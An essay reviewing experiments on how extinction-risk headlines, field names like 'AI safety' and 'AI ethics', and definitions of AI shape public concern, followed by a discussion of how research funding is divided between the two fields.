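Critics of AI safety have long suspected that warnings about extinction draw attention away from harm that AI is already doing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this on 10,800 people in three online experiments in 2024. They registered their hypotheses in advance and ran two of the experiments in the United States and one in both the United States and Britain.

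Participants were randomly assigned to one of four groups. One group read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read about present harms such as bias, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in topic but not in style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely each outcome was and how much it would matter.

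Headlines about extinction strengthened people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about present harms, and in the first experiment they strengthened the belief that AI could cause such harms, by 0.18 points.

The best evidence for distraction comes from the second experiment. People who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested, this result just missed the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.051, with a threshold of 0.05). In the third and largest experiment, the difference was 0.11 points in the opposite direction, too small to distinguish from chance.

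These experiments are good evidence that reading about extinction does not make people stop caring about bias or lost jobs, at least in the short run. They are weaker evidence about politics, because participants could rate every risk as a serious concern, while governments and newspapers have to divide limited money and space. The participants were also members of the public rather than officials or grant-makers, and they read a few headlines rather than several years of news. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes cautiously says that people who discuss long-term risks do not automatically pay less attention to present ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the result leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

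*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), a philosophical review, calls the fear that talk of extinction distracts political attention from present harms "largely unsupported", because attention to those harms has held steady or grown alongside such talk. This is a fair reply to the claim that attention to present harms has collapsed. It doesn't show how much attention they would have received without that talk, since ChatGPT made people more interested in almost everything about AI.

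People who campaign on AI want to know what moves the public. Trippenbach and colleagues (2025), who work for advocacy and campaign organisations, argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public engagement. When they tested messages, they found more concern about subjects close to people's lives, such as jobs, relationships or mental health. This fits Hoes and Gilardi's finding that people think present harms are more likely than extinction.

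### Experiments that change the words

Experiments with headlines about extinction and bias cannot isolate the effect of a name, because the two kinds of headline describe different events. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, came closer to doing so in a set of pilot studies for the effective altruism movement. It showed about 2,100 American adults a name, a description without the name, or both, and asked how much they liked what they were shown. "Existential risk reduction" and "global catastrophic risk reduction" had the same description, so any difference between the two would have to come from the name.

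Among the names shown alone, "global catastrophic risk reduction" did fairly well and "existential security" did poorly. People mostly liked the names less than the descriptions, largely because more of them gave a neutral answer when they saw only a name. They may not have known what the name meant. This is a problem for a term like "AI existential safety", which people need explained before it can persuade them.

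In a second study, about 1,200 British adults rated "AI safety" among the most likeable of seven causes and movements, above effective altruism and action on climate change. Each name came with a description, so the study doesn't show how much the name itself affected the ratings. It also did not include "AI ethics" or "AI security".

A third study, of about 1,400 Americans, left the names out and varied the description of work on AI risk. It described the work either as making advanced AI safe "through research and regulation" or as preventing threats that could lead to human extinction. Across the study's eight causes, people generally preferred the milder description. But the two descriptions of AI risk differ in both the harm and the remedy, so it is hard to tell which difference people responded to.

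Rethink Priorities also let people bet on some of the results beforehand, and the bettors' favourite was wrong in four of six cases. For example, the bettors expected the British to prefer "effective giving" to "AI safety". This is a reason to distrust confident advice about names, such as the proposal from around 2017 to replace "AI risk" with "AI accidents".

Other experiments have varied the name of the technology rather than the name of the field. In one described by Tech Monitor, people thought "artificial intelligence" was more complex, more like a human being and less controllable than a "computer program". A name can therefore affect how controllable people think a system is before they know what it does. However, GovAI's *Appendix C*, the technical appendix to a public opinion survey, reports that people's answers on whether the technology needs careful management did not depend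 on whether the question used "AI", "robots" or both.

Definitions can also affect how people think about AI. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) reports a pilot survey in which 250 people answered questions about AI before and after reading one of five definitions, all of which described AI as a way of finding patterns in data. About a fifth said their understanding had changed, and the two most effective definitions made people less inclined to describe AI as conscious. The institute's larger experiments, with 7,867 people, tested messages about bias in AI and did not vary the name of the field.

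In practice, a field's name might influence which harms people think of, and an experiment on medical AI comes closer to testing this. In *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025), participants listed harms that a medical AI system might cause. Some read a story first, some read and discussed one, and a control group did neither. The control group mostly named damage to health, loss of a service and breaches of privacy. People who had discussed a story also named political and cultural harms, which nobody in the other groups mentioned.

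The researchers measured this variety with Shannon entropy, which is higher when answers are spread more evenly over more categories. The control group's answers scored 2.3, about as varied as if they were spread evenly over five kinds of harm. Answers from the group that discussed a story scored 3.7, equivalent to an even spread over 13 kinds. A story gives people much more to think about than a two-word name, so a name probably has a smaller effect. But the experiment shows that what people have just been thinking about can change which harms they see.

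None of these experiments described the same project as "AI ethics" to one group, "AI safety" to a second and "AI security" to a third. Such a test would be cheap to run on the public, but testing people who review papers, award grants or write laws would provide more evidence about how the names affect research and policy.

### Who gets the money

Names could have their largest effect through funding, but the evidence for this is the thinnest. AlgorithmWatch's figure of $336 million covers one grant-maker's spending on safety, with no matching figure for ethics. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh think money may be among the main causes of hostility between the fields, but they did not test this.

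The closest evidence comes from Bo and colleagues, who also interviewed 17 researchers. One governance researcher said of the conference meant to unite the fields that "the safety groups have money and presence". In the survey, however, technical, sociotechnical and governance researchers did not differ significantly in how much a lack of funds kept them from research with human participants. Bo and colleagues did not ask about funding in general, and they grouped respondents by discipline, not by whether they called their work safety or ethics.

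Cost may explain some differences that critics attribute to the name. One researcher lost a grant and had to abandon a study of people working with AI, which was estimated to cost $300,000. Another said a typical computational paper costs less than $1,000. Silva and Oduro found that 94 percent of safety papers relied on automated measurements and about 1 percent studied people. Researchers short of time and money would tend to choose automated measurements whatever they called their field, but ethicists, who presumably face similar prices, studied people about ten times as often.

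Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $88,240 to Rethink Priorities for experiments on how the public responds to different ways of branding effective altruism and longtermism.

Even a complete list of grants to "AI safety" and "AI ethics" would be hard to interpret, because applicants choose their words to suit funders. A fairer test would be to send reviewers the same proposal under different titles. Researchers already adjust their wording for colleagues. One technical researcher told Bo and colleagues that studies of people might appeal more to the safety community if researchers changed the terms and the stated motivation. A doctoral student, whose supervisor cared only about benchmarks and general AI, planned to include the social questions that seemed important "while on the surface making it still look like an AI research PhD". Anyone who classified that thesis by its title and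 abstract would probably misclassify it.
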